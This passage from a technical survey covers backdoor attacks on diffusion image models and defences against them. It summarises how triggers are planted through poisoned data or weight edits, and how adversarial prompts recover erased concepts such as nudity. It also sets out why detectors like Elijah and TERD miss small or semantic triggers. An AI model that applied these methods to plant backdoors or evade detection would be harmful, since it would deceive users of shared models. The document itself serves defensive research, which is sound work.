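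Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built their method, AdvUnlearn, on an earlier one called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Let ε_0 be a frozen copy of the original model, c_e the name of the concept to erase and ∅ an empty prompt. ESD trains the model to output this when it receives c_e:

ε_0(x_t | ∅) − η · [ε_0(x_t | c_e) − ε_0(x_t | ∅)]

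The part in square brackets is what the concept's name adds to the predicted noise. ESD moves the prediction in the opposite direction, by a distance that η controls, so the image moves away from the concept.

ESD alone is easy to get around. Prompts with a few extra tokens can bring the concept back, so AdvUnlearn looks for such prompts during training. Its inner search finds a prompt c′ that makes the current model behave as the original did when asked for the concept:

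c* = argmin over c′ near c_e of E ‖ε_θ(x_t | c′) − ε_0(x_t | c_e)‖²

The outer step applies the ESD loss to c* and adds a retention term, which keeps the model's output unchanged for harmless prompts c_r:

min over θ of ℓ_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · E ‖ε_θ(x_t | c_r) − ε_0(x_t | c_r)‖²

Each of the 1,000 training iterations works like this:

1. Put a random vector in front of the concept's name.
2. Adjust the vector for 30 gradient steps to bring the concept back.
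3. Draw five harmless prompts from a list of 243, such as "a photo of a [object]".
4. Update the weights once, using the loss above.

The two levels minimise different losses, so this is not strictly a min-max problem, and neither is an alternating version of Elijah.

The table shows the results for erasing nudity. The ASR is the share of test prompts for which a separate attack made the model produce nudity by adding five tokens to the prompt.

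| Training | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial search | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| ESD with search and retention term | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| ESD with search and retention term | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Training the denoiser with the search lowered the ASR by 30 points but damaged the images. Adding the retention term repaired most of the damage but removed most of the protection. Training the text encoder instead produced a much better compromise, so Zhang and colleagues adopted that version. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original model and 0.302 for ESD on the denoiser.

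It is unclear how much of the final result comes from the search. The text encoder reached an even lower ASR without the search, but its images were ruined, and no version in the comparison combines the text encoder and the retention term without a search. A shorter search did weaken the protection. With one gradient step instead of 30, the ASR was 28.9% and the FID was 19.92.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects the ASR. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that might lead to nudity, and the ASR was 21.1% with this filter and 38.0% without it. A retention term can evidently preserve some of what the defender wants to remove. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot filter the prompts in this way, although a trigger that is a rare string is unlikely to appear in them.

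AdvUnlearn worked better on narrower concepts. It reduced the ASR to 2% for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD, and the FID stayed below 18.1. But an attack that optimises an embedding instead of choosing words still succeeded in 28% of cases for Van Gogh's style, 36% for churches and 39.4% for nudity. Training against embeddings therefore does not guarantee protection against a more thorough embedding search.

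The method runs a new search before every weight update, which takes a lot of computing. On one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, an iteration took 78.57 seconds with 30 search steps and 12.13 seconds with one, so 1,000 iterations would take about 22 hours or 3.4 hours. Users can avoid repeating some of this computation by moving the repaired encoder to a related model without further training. The transferred encoder lowered the ASR from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, which is less closely related to the original model.

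### RACE, STEREO and later methods

*R.A.C.E* (2024) also adds adversarial training to ESD. Existing prompt attacks took too much computation to run inside a training loop, so *R.A.C.E* searches over text embeddings at a single timestep. *STEREO* (2025) alternates between searching for adversarial tokens and erasing the concept again, which resembles the loop described earlier for noise triggers.

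*SuMa* (2025) compared RACE and STEREO. The embedding attack still recovered concepts that RACE had erased, while STEREO withstood the attack but reduced image quality. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a trade-off in existing methods between robustness and computational efficiency. Its method, S-GRACE, uses semantic information from the text encoder to guide the adversarial search. *AEGIS* (2026) takes only one search step per update and does not use a list of harmless prompts.

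Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that searching over prompts alone is too narrow. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) varied the starting noise adaptively during erasure, which lowered the success rate of one prompt attack against ESD from 45.7% to 35.6% with the same erasure loss. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that robust erasure can block adversarial text while leaving the concept's visual features in the model, where tests that bypass the prompt can still find them.

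All these methods start from a concept the defender has chosen. AdvUnlearn's inner search needs the original model's output for that concept as its goal. A backdoor defender usually doesn't know the target, so they don't have such an output.

### Erasing a concept that has a planted trigger

The erasure experiments in *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe et al., 2025) give the defender an advantage, because the defender erases the same concept that the attacker targets. The attacker first ties a random string, "rhWPpSuE", to the concept. The defender, who doesn't know about the string, then erases the concept. If the string still produces images of the concept, the backdoor has survived.

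They planted the trigger in four ways:

- They fine-tuned the text encoder.
- They rewrote the cross-attention matrices, as EvilEdit does.
- They trained small additions to every layer of the denoiser, so that it responded to the string as the original model did to the concept.
- They fine-tuned the model on image–caption pairs, 1% of which paired the string with pictures of the concept.

The table shows how often the string still produced the erased object, such as a bird or a ship, for three pairs of erasure methods. RECE adds an adversarial search to UCE, and RECELER adds one to ESD. MACE has no adversarial search and appears beside AdvUnlearn only for completeness. A ten-class classifier judged the images, so a score of about 10% means the backdoor is gone.

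| Erasure method | Adversarial search | ASR, text encoder | ASR, cross-attention | ASR, whole denoiser | ASR, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | No | 9.8% | 92.0% | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| RECE | Yes | 12.1% | 6.3% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| ESD | No | 8.5% | 38.0% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| RECELER | Yes | 11.9% | 11.7% | 34.9% | 39.1% |
| MACE | No | 13.0% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | Yes | 82.8% | 44.1% | 61.6% | 28.4% |

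The comparison of UCE with RECE is the clearest evidence that an inner search can remove a text trigger the defender doesn't know. UCE left the cross-attention backdoor almost intact, while RECE removed it. With celebrities instead of objects, the ASR fell from 68.9% to zero. The search did not remove triggers embedded in the whole denoiser or introduced through poisoned data.

RECE's inner search probably explains both results. With W the current cross-attention matrix and W_0 the original one, it finds the embedding

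c_adv = argmin over c of ‖W · c − W_0 · c_e‖² + λ‖c‖²

The search has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient steps. It looks for any embedding that the current matrices map the way the original matrices mapped the concept. The cross-attention backdoor makes the matrices map the trigger this way, so the search covers it. A backdoor spread across all the denoiser's layers can work without creating such a match, in which case the search would miss it.

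RECELER also removes the cross-attention backdoor, and it halves the ASR of the backdoor in the whole denoiser. It may work better there because it finds its adversarial prompts by gradient descent through the denoiser. But it also damages other content. In the celebrity test, erasing one face with RECELER reduced recognition of other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%, even without a backdoor. With AdvUnlearn, recognition stayed at 91.7%.

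AdvUnlearn did worst against the backdoor in the text encoder, the component it trains. Methods that change the denoiser block this backdoor easily, because the trigger and the concept's name lead to the same embedding and the denoiser no longer responds to it. AdvUnlearn changes how the encoder embeds the concept's name but leaves the denoiser able to generate the concept, so the encoder can still map the trigger to an embedding that produces it. Training the encoder gave the best compromise for erasure, but it may be the wrong choice against planted triggers.

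The perturbation budget also limits AdvUnlearn. Its search puts a vector in front of the concept's name, so it never tries a prompt without that name. In the tests with objects and celebrities, the trigger replaces the name, so the search does not cover it. In a third test, Braun and colleagues put the trigger in front of 931 sexual prompts, which is much closer to what AdvUnlearn searches. With the trigger in the whole denoiser, the number of exposed body parts rose only from 18 to 38 after AdvUnlearn, compared with 52 to 819 after RECE.

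Braun and colleagues used AdvUnlearn with one search step because this took seven hours rather than 30 per 1,000 iterations. A longer search might have removed more of the backdoors, but it would not have covered prompts without the concept's name.

The backdoor's remaining strength also depends on when the defender stops training. AdvUnlearn erased the concept within 100 iterations, but at that point the trigger in the whole denoiser still worked better than at the end of training. A defender who stops as soon as the concept's name no longer produces it would therefore leave a stronger backdoor than the table shows.

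### Removing a trigger that the defender knows

If the defender knows the trigger, the repair needs no search. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, call their method Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance (SKD-CAG). A backdoored model still responds normally to a prompt without the trigger, so they use that response as the training target for the same prompt with the trigger:

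L = (1 − a) · L_pred + a · L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between the two noise predictions and serves as the invariance target for text. L_attn is the mean squared difference between the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image uses each token. The trigger's own tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the researchers tried matching their maps to random noise, to a black image (no attention) or to the maps of random words. They set a to 0.5.

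The experiments covered two backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One, triggered by the phrase "New Trigger", adds a patch to the top-left corner of the image. The other turns the whole image black and white. People judged the results on 100 prompts. The ASR in the table is 100% minus the reported removal rate. The quality score is CLIP-IQA, which rates how good an image looks.

| Repair | ASR, patch | Quality, patch | ASR, black and white | Quality, black and white |
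|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 0.65 | not reported | 0.70 |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 80% | 0.58 | 41% | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning on the original images | 3% | 0.67 | 19% | 0.64 |
| Distillation, no attention maps | 3% | 0.69 | 10% | 0.70 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 0% | 0.69 | 15% | 0.71 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 2% | 0.71 | 7% | 0.72 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 55% | 0.67 | 24% | 0.71 |

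Most of the improvement comes from the simple distillation loss. In the best versions, attention maps lower the ASR by another three points for each backdoor, but a difference that small isn't reliable with 100 prompts. The black-and-white results are also harder to judge without a starting ASR. For the patch, the starting ASR must have been high, because 80% of the images still had the patch after concept erasure.

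ESD performed badly even though the defender gave it the exact trigger as the concept to erase. More training didn't help. The attack success rate was 91% after 200 epochs, 80% after 400 and 87% after 600. ESD pushes the whole image away from what the trigger produces, and the resulting images were blurred. An adversarial training loop against backdoors should therefore use AdvUnlearn's search but not its erasure loss.

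Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, work on the compressed image, or latent, instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate images with and without the trigger, average the latents of each group, and take the difference as the trigger's effect.
2. Compare each region of a new image's latent with that effect.
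3. Replace the regions that match closely with the latent from the clean prompt, and blend the surrounding regions at half strength.
4. Blur the result slightly to hide the joins.

This removed the patch from all 100-plus test images, with a CLIP-IQA score of 0.70. (The abstract calls this a CLIP score, which is a different measure.) It only partly removed the black-and-white effect, and Jha and colleagues give no figure for that result. The effect covers the whole image, so there is no single region to replace.

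The published steps change the latents, not the weights, so the backdoor would stay in the model. They also need the latent from the same prompt without the trigger, and a defender who can run that prompt could just use the normal image it produces. SKD-CAG is more useful here because it repairs the weights for everyone who later uses the model.

### Replacing the known trigger with a search

An inner search could supply the trigger that SKD-CAG needs. The defender would attach a free vector v to many ordinary prompts, search for a value of v that seems to activate a backdoor, and then train the model to ignore it:

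min over θ of E ‖ε_θ(x_t | s + v) − ε_f(x_t | s)‖²

Here ε_f is a frozen copy of the suspect model. The defender would add a retention term for harmless prompts and repeat the search until it found nothing. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

The search may not have to find the exact trigger. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained against only the word "New", the full trigger "New Trigger" had an ASR of 1%. When they trained against only "Trigger", the ASR was 5%. Their conclusion that the method works in all practical scenarios is too strong, because each test gave the defender half of a two-word trigger. Teaching a model to ignore a common word such as "new" could also make it follow normal prompts less well. CLIP-IQA would not detect this because it doesn't compare the image with the prompt.

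The harder problem is choosing the search objective, because the equivariance error has no counterpart for words. Adding "cat" to a prompt should change the image a lot, so a search for the vector that changes the output most would mainly find ordinary, vivid words.

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two signs that detectors use to recognise a triggered prompt. The images stay similar when other words in the prompt change, and the cross-attention maps of different tokens take on a similar structure. An inner search could aim for either sign, but clean models can show the first one too. For example, an embedding that means "black-and-white photograph" would affect every prompt in the same way as the style backdoor above, and training the model to ignore it would remove a normal ability.

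A clean reference model would help. Many shared models are modified versions of a public one, so the defender could search for the vector on which the suspect model and the public model ε_0 disagree most:

max over v of E ‖ε_θ(x_t | s + v) − ε_0(x_t | s + v)‖²

Ordinary words should affect both models in much the same way, so their effects would largely cancel. Legitimate fine-tuning would still cause some differences between them. If the defender doesn't need what the fine-tuning added, using the public model would be simpler.

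The computing time is manageable if the defender uses each search result for many updates. In AdvUnlearn, each extra search step took about 2.3 seconds, and the rest of an iteration took about ten seconds. At those speeds, ten rounds, each with 100 search steps and 200 updates, would take around six hours.

### Triggers made of meaning or grammar

Newer attacks have no fixed string that a search could recover. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole scene as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The attack, SemBD, edits the cross-attention matrices so that 11 different descriptions of the scene all produce the attacker's target. It also trains the model to behave normally when part of the description is missing. SemBD had an attack success rate of 100% on 100 new descriptions written by a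 language model.

The trigger is fairly specific. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts that left out the object activated the backdoor 3% of the time, and prompts that left out the setting did so 17.8% of the time. In SDXL, a larger model, these rates were 0% and 30%, and prompts that left out the subject activated the backdoor 37.8% of the time.

A search over embeddings might find this trigger more easily than a rare string, because many nearby embeddings activate it. Repairing the model is harder, because SKD-CAG relies on the model's response to the prompt without the trigger, and here the trigger is the prompt's ordinary content. Removing it leaves nothing to draw, and training the model to ignore it would stop users from getting a picture of a cat and a butterfly. The defender would need a clean reference model to supply the correct output. Without one, they could try training on descriptions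 with one element missing, which usually produce normal images, but those images would not show the complete scene.

SemBD is also hard to detect. Four detectors flagged between 2% and 25.8% of its triggered prompts. Three of these rates are close to or below the rates for a clean model, so those detectors hardly responded to the backdoor. The meaning-based trigger only partly explains this, because the attacker's target also contains several objects, which spreads out the attention maps. When Chen and colleagues used a single-object target, the two detectors that rely on attention maps caught 98% and 100% of the triggered prompts. An inner search based on attention maps might therefore work against simple targets.

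Ordinary repairs worked poorly. Fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Pruning half of the weights reduced the ASR to zero but worsened image quality, nearly doubling the FID from 23.83 to 47.53.

A sentence pattern can also be a trigger. IBA, an attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses a rare order of word types, which a sentence such as "The cat on the sofa stares at birds" would follow. They trained the text encoder to produce the target for any sentence with this pattern, and to respond normally when someone swaps, adds or deletes words. A search like AdvUnlearn's adds a vector in front of the prompt, which breaks the pattern and could switch off the backdoor the defender is looking for. A better search would change the words but keep the pattern, which the defender would have to guess.

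IBA's developers reported an ASR of 97.5%, and three detectors caught 3% or less of its triggered prompts. When Chen and colleagues tested it, the ASR was 66.2%, a newer detector caught 83% of the triggered prompts, and the FID on normal prompts was 48.70, about twice that of a clean model. A user could notice that loss of image quality without searching for a trigger.

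## Tests against stronger attacks

Most results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade a defence. Their triggers are usually visible patterns in the starting noise, and they need a poison rate of around 10%. Newer attacks drop these features one at a time, and their designers report that Elijah and TERD fail against them. None of these designers tested their attacks against adversarial training of the diffusion model itself, so their results are only indirect evidence of how a min-max defence would perform.

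### Elijah and TERD in a shared benchmark

BackdoorDM is the closest thing to a neutral test, because Lin and colleagues tested other teams' defences against other teams' attacks. One of the attacks, which they call InviBackdoor, comes from Li, Ma and Cheng's *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024).

For Elijah, the appendix gives changes in MSE and FID instead of ASR. The table adds these changes to the undefended scores. All models are CIFAR-10 DDPMs with 10% poisoning and a cartoon cat as the target. A higher MSE after the repair means the output is further from the cat.

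| Attack | MSE, before and after Elijah | FID, before and after Elijah | Inputs TERD classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02, 0.36 | 18.21, 18.57 | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03, 0.16 | 13.50, 15.03 | 100% |
| TrojDiff | 0.07, 0.11 | 19.71, 31.36 | 100% |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095, 0.095 | 58.19, 18.93 | not tested |

Elijah removed the BadDiffusion backdoor and left image quality almost unchanged, as in the original paper. For TrojDiff, An and colleagues reported complete removal and a 4% rise in FID, whereas here FID rose by 59% and the error barely changed. Lin and colleagues ran the repair for 500 epochs on TrojDiff, compared with 11 on BadDiffusion, which may explain the larger rise in FID. The small change in error is hard to interpret because TrojDiff's undefended error was 0.07 at every poison rate from 10% to 90%, and so may reflect a fixed difference in how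 the images were processed.

The InviBackdoor row is weak evidence because the benchmark's copy was a damaged model that had hardly learned the backdoor. With the same limit on trigger size and a cat as the target, Li and colleagues (not the DIFF2 team) reported an error of 0.00001 and an FID of 12.56. Elijah's training on clean images probably repaired the general damage to the benchmark's copy, which would explain why FID fell by 39 points.

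TERD's perfect scores in Lin and colleagues' tests agree with those of Mo and colleagues. But Lin and colleagues used standard triggers (a grey box and a Hello Kitty picture). TERD had already missed most BadDiffusion models with the triggers that Truong and Le chose to be difficult.

The benchmark's other two defences protect text-to-image models. T2IShield uses attention maps to look for triggered prompts, then edits out the trigger. It reduced the ASR to zero for all five attacks that replace one object with another, but accuracy on normal prompts also fell from between 71% and 84% to zero. Either the repair destroyed the models or there is a scoring error. The second defence, which replaces words in the prompt with synonyms, left accuracy almost unchanged but had an erratic effect on the ASR. The rate fell from 88.7% to 40.0% for one attack and rose from 40.3% to 83.3% for another.

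### Triggers that people cannot see

Li and colleagues' attack breaks the assumption that a trigger is a recognisable picture. Their main CIFAR-10 trigger changes each value of the starting noise by at most 0.2. With 5% poisoning, the model's error to the target was 0.0031, and its FID was 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model. They tried four defences and measured the error instead of the ASR:

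- Fine-tuning on the whole clean training set for five epochs left an error of 0.0070, so the model still produced the target.
- Adversarial neuron pruning, used to expose the target, gave errors between 0.19 and 0.28 and images that were black or meaningless.
- Clipping raised the error only from 0.0031 to 0.0035 and left FID at 11.76. With 50% poisoning, it did not change the error at all.
- Elijah recovered a noisy pattern that made the model produce black images.

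Li and colleagues conclude that pruning, clipping and Elijah are totally ineffective, but the trigger's invisibility may not be the main reason. The pruning search was already unstable against BadDiffusion's visible triggers, so another collapse is weak evidence about this attack.

The sampler probably explains the clipping result. Li and colleagues built their backdoor for samplers that add no fresh noise, where the denoiser removes roughly the whole trigger from the start. The clean image implied by its prediction differs from the target by at most about one copy of the trigger, or 0.2 per value, so clipping removes little. With BadDiffusion, the implied image contains about 80 times the trigger. A visible trigger built for samplers that add no fresh noise should therefore also be much harder to stop by clipping.

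The sampler also affects Elijah, whose fixed shift factor of one half does not suit these samplers. Li and colleagues show the result for only one model and give no score for it. They also assume that a bad copy of the trigger makes the repair useless, but An and colleagues' results for VillanDiffusion cast doubt on this.

### Small triggers without a pattern

In *UIBDiffusion*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) test whether a search can recover a trigger that is both small and patternless. On CIFAR-10, they report that their trigger changes each value in an image by at most 0.04 and has a total length of 1.80, compared with 0.47 and 6.21 for earlier triggers. With 5% poisoning, they report an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion.

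Elijah detected none of Han and colleagues' backdoored models at poison rates from 5% to 90%, and the ASR stayed at 100% after its repair. The repair improved FID by 0.98 at a 5% poison rate, hardly changed it at 10%, and worsened it by 5 to 15 points at higher rates. TERD correctly accepted all the ordinary noise, but it also accepted all the triggered noise. Han and colleagues also ran Elijah on grey-box and stop-sign backdoors, and the patterns it recovered activated both. This suggests that their copy of Elijah worked, although most of the comparison scores come from the original Elijah and TERD papers.

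### Very low poison rates

*TooBad* challenges the assumptions that an attacker must poison a large share of the data and that the trigger has no particular effect on a clean model. Its triggers already push a clean model's output towards the target, so the backdoor needs less training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
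|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

A poison rate of 0.2% is 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Truong and Le, who developed both TooBad and PureDiffusion, then tested three detectors, including their own. The next table gives the share of backdoored models each detected. The full attack limits both the trigger's largest value and the number of values it changes. Each middle column shows the results with one of these limits removed.

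| Detector | VillanDiffusion | TooBad, no limit on size | TooBad, no limit on number | TooBad, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 15% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

TERD and PureDiffusion found most of the backdoors when trigger size was not limited, but missed most of them when it was, even when the trigger could change every value. Because the attack is otherwise the same, this comparison is the best evidence that small triggers are hard to recover.

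The exact zeros are less convincing. *TooBad* also gives an overall accuracy of 0% for all three detectors. Accuracy differs from the detection rate elsewhere in the same results, so it seems to include clean models. An accuracy of zero would then mean that every detector misjudged every clean model too. The distances are also odd. The stated limits allow a trigger length of at most 3.7, yet TERD's recovered patterns were about 40 away from the trigger. Those patterns must have had a length of at least 36, and TERD normally flags patterns that large.

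*TooBad* does not test removal, so it reports no ASR after a repair. It plots FID for undefended models and reports better image quality than with the other two attacks.

### How small a trigger can be

A noise trigger cannot be arbitrarily small and still work reliably without the target also appearing in ordinary images. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so a trigger of length d shifts it by d standard deviations in one direction. If d is small, triggered and ordinary noise overlap heavily, and no model can tell them apart reliably. Suppose a share A of triggered inputs produces the target. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, the share of ordinary inputs that also produces it is at least

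Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − d)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table applies this to triggers that work 99% of the time.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Length | Smallest share of ordinary images that show the target |
|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion, published size | 1.8 | 70% |
| TooBad, largest size within its limits | 3.7 | 8% |
| Li and colleagues, at most 0.1 per value | 5.5 | below 0.1% |
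| Grey box, at a change of 1 per value | 24 | practically 0% |

UIBDiffusion's figures cannot all describe the same trigger. A model with an ASR of 100% at that size would produce the hat for most ordinary inputs, and its FID would be very poor. If the paper measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the trigger would be twice as long, but 10% of ordinary inputs would still produce the hat. The trigger in the noise was probably stronger than the one in the size comparison. TooBad's figures are also doubtful, because an ASR of 98% within its limits implies that about 5% of ordinary images show the target.

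This lets defenders check for a backdoor with little compute and no search, by generating a few hundred ordinary images and looking for one that keeps recurring. An attacker needs a longer trigger to escape this check. The trigger's length must be at least 5.4, or about 0.1 per value if it covers the whole image, to achieve 99% success with at most one accidental target in 1,000 images.

### Backdoors outside the starting noise

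*BadRSSD* moves the backdoor into the learned representations of a self-supervised diffusion transformer, instead of a standard DDPM. These representations are the compressed image descriptions the model uses internally. *BadRSSD* also tests DisDet, which checks whether the starting noise differs statistically from ordinary Gaussian noise. The rows use 5% poisoning unless marked, and the TERD row shows one of two settings.

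| Defence | BadDiffusion: ASR before and after | BadDiffusion: change in FID | BadRSSD: ASR before and after | BadRSSD: change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet | 71.0%, 8.3% | −0.58 | 94.7%, 92.6% | +4.63 |
| Elijah | 71.0%, 4.0% | −0.23 | 94.7%, 93.7% | −0.89 |
| Elijah, 50% poisoning | 92.7%, 6.1% | +0.52 | almost 100%, 98.7% | +8.5 |
| TERD | 71.0%, 8.1% | −0.36 | 94.7%, 92.4% | +8.16 |

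Before any defence, the FID was 38.52 for BadRSSD and 47.26 for BadDiffusion on the same kind of model. BadRSSD's average error relative to its target was 0.12, so an ASR of 94.7% must depend on a fairly loose definition of success.

*BadRSSD* attributes the defences' failure partly to a subtle trigger with no fixed location, but its experiments stamp a patch in the corner of an input image. A likelier reason is that Elijah and TERD look for a trigger in the starting noise, whereas this one is in the input image. The paper also describes Elijah as a pruning method, but An and colleagues' original repairs the model by fine-tuning, so the paper may have tested a different version.

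Li and colleagues' second attack shows the same problem in an image-editing model. The trigger is a change of at most 0.04 per value in the photograph the user wants to edit, and it differs for each photograph. The backdoored model had an FID of 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean one, and an error of 0.0069 relative to the target. The starting noise is normal, so it contains no trigger for Elijah to find.

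An inner search over the photograph could include this trigger, because its size is similar to the perturbation budgets that classifier defences use. The search could look for a separate perturbation for each photograph, as PGD does. The training target would also be simpler than for noise triggers. Invariance would be appropriate, since a barely visible change to the photograph should hardly alter the edited picture.

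Other triggers have no useful size limit. *Gungnir* (2025) uses the artistic style of an input image as the trigger, and reports that it easily bypasses Elijah and TERD and resists fine-tuning, though its ASR may be slightly lower than that of earlier attacks. A change of style can alter every pixel substantially, so a limit on pixel changes loose enough to include it would also allow changes to the content. The backdoor in *TEMPO-Diffusion* needs no trigger in the input. Elijah often recovers a pattern that activates it, but has to search one image class at a time, with several restarts, and then generate 512 images for someone to inspect, which are often ambiguous. Repeating this in every round of a min-max loop would multiply the work.

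### What small triggers mean for adversarial training

Small triggers may be easier to train against than to recover, though this is an inference from separate results. Briglia and colleagues' budget easily includes the triggers of Li and colleagues, UIBDiffusion and TooBad. Wang and colleagues' budget on CIFAR-10 is less than a tenth of the length that a reliable hidden trigger needs.

A small trigger is also closer to ordinary inputs. An ideal denoiser starts to respond when half of the trigger is present. For a trigger of length 5.5, a random starting perturbation within Briglia and colleagues' budget would reach that point only in a five-standard-deviation event, compared with 20 standard deviations for the grey box. That is still too rare to rely on, but a gradient step has much less distance to cover. Gao and colleagues' classifier results for blended and patch triggers are consistent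 with this.

Recovering a small trigger is harder because the denoiser's ordinary errors can more easily hide its weaker signal. If the denoiser leaves half the trigger out of its prediction, as in BadDiffusion, the squared equivariance error is about 8 for a trigger of length 5.5 and 147 for the grey box. Broad training only has to correct the denoiser's response in the trigger's direction, without identifying the trigger. This advantage disappears at the noisiest timestep for backdoors such as Li and colleagues', which are built for samplers that add no fresh noise.

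To check the inference, a researcher could plant backdoors with the same target, poison rate and sampler but with trigger lengths from about 5 to 24. They would then compare three repairs: adversarial fine-tuning with the equivariance target and a large budget, fine-tuning with random perturbations of the same size, and Elijah. The important measures are the ASR with the real trigger, the FID, and whether a new search finds another working pattern. If the inference is right, adversarial fine-tuning should improve relative to Elijah as the triggers get smaller.

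A loop that trains only against recovered patterns may also leave the backdoor in place, even when those patterns work as triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* searched backdoored classifiers for alternative triggers and fine-tuned them on correctly labelled images containing those triggers. On CIFAR-10, the triggers used in training still had an ASR above 95% for three of the attacks. For a fourth, the ASR fell to near chance on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100. These tests covered only classifiers and a single round of repair.

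### How far to trust these tests

The people who designed the attacks ran most of these tests, and they had little reason to make the defences work as well as possible. Their results often disagree. With 5% poisoning, UIBDiffusion has an ASR of 100% in its own paper and 16% in *TooBad*. Han and colleagues report that Elijah removes VillanDiffusion's backdoor completely, but in *TooBad* Elijah detects only 15% of VillanDiffusion models. An attack usually looks strongest in the paper that introduces it, though differences in triggers and settings may explain some of the disagreement.

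Defence papers have the opposite bias. In 2024, Truong and Le tested PureDiffusion mainly on BadDiffusion and wrote that the defence could easily be adapted to other attacks, but their later attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

Few of the tests retuned the defence for the new attack. Elijah needs a different shift factor against Li and colleagues' attack, and it might need lower detection thresholds for small triggers. *TEMPO-Diffusion* did try several weightings for Elijah's search, and the strongest generally gave the clearest triggers. A fair test would let the defender adapt to the kind of attack without revealing the trigger or the target.

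The models are also small. Most of the tests use 32×32 images, and the attacks do not always transfer to larger ones. When Lin and colleagues trained BadDiffusion on CelebA-HQ at 256×256 pixels with 50% poisoning, the attack had barely worked after 50 epochs, with an error to the target of 0.26 and an FID of 57.43. They suggest it needed longer training.

Some later defence research accepts the criticism of trigger recovery. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) argues that existing removal methods rely heavily on accurate reconstruction of the trigger, which is very difficult when triggers vary so much. It proposes detecting and removing backdoors by checking how consistent the model's noise predictions are over time. The argument about reconstruction applies more to input filters such as TERD's than to repairs, which can succeed with a poor copy of the trigger.
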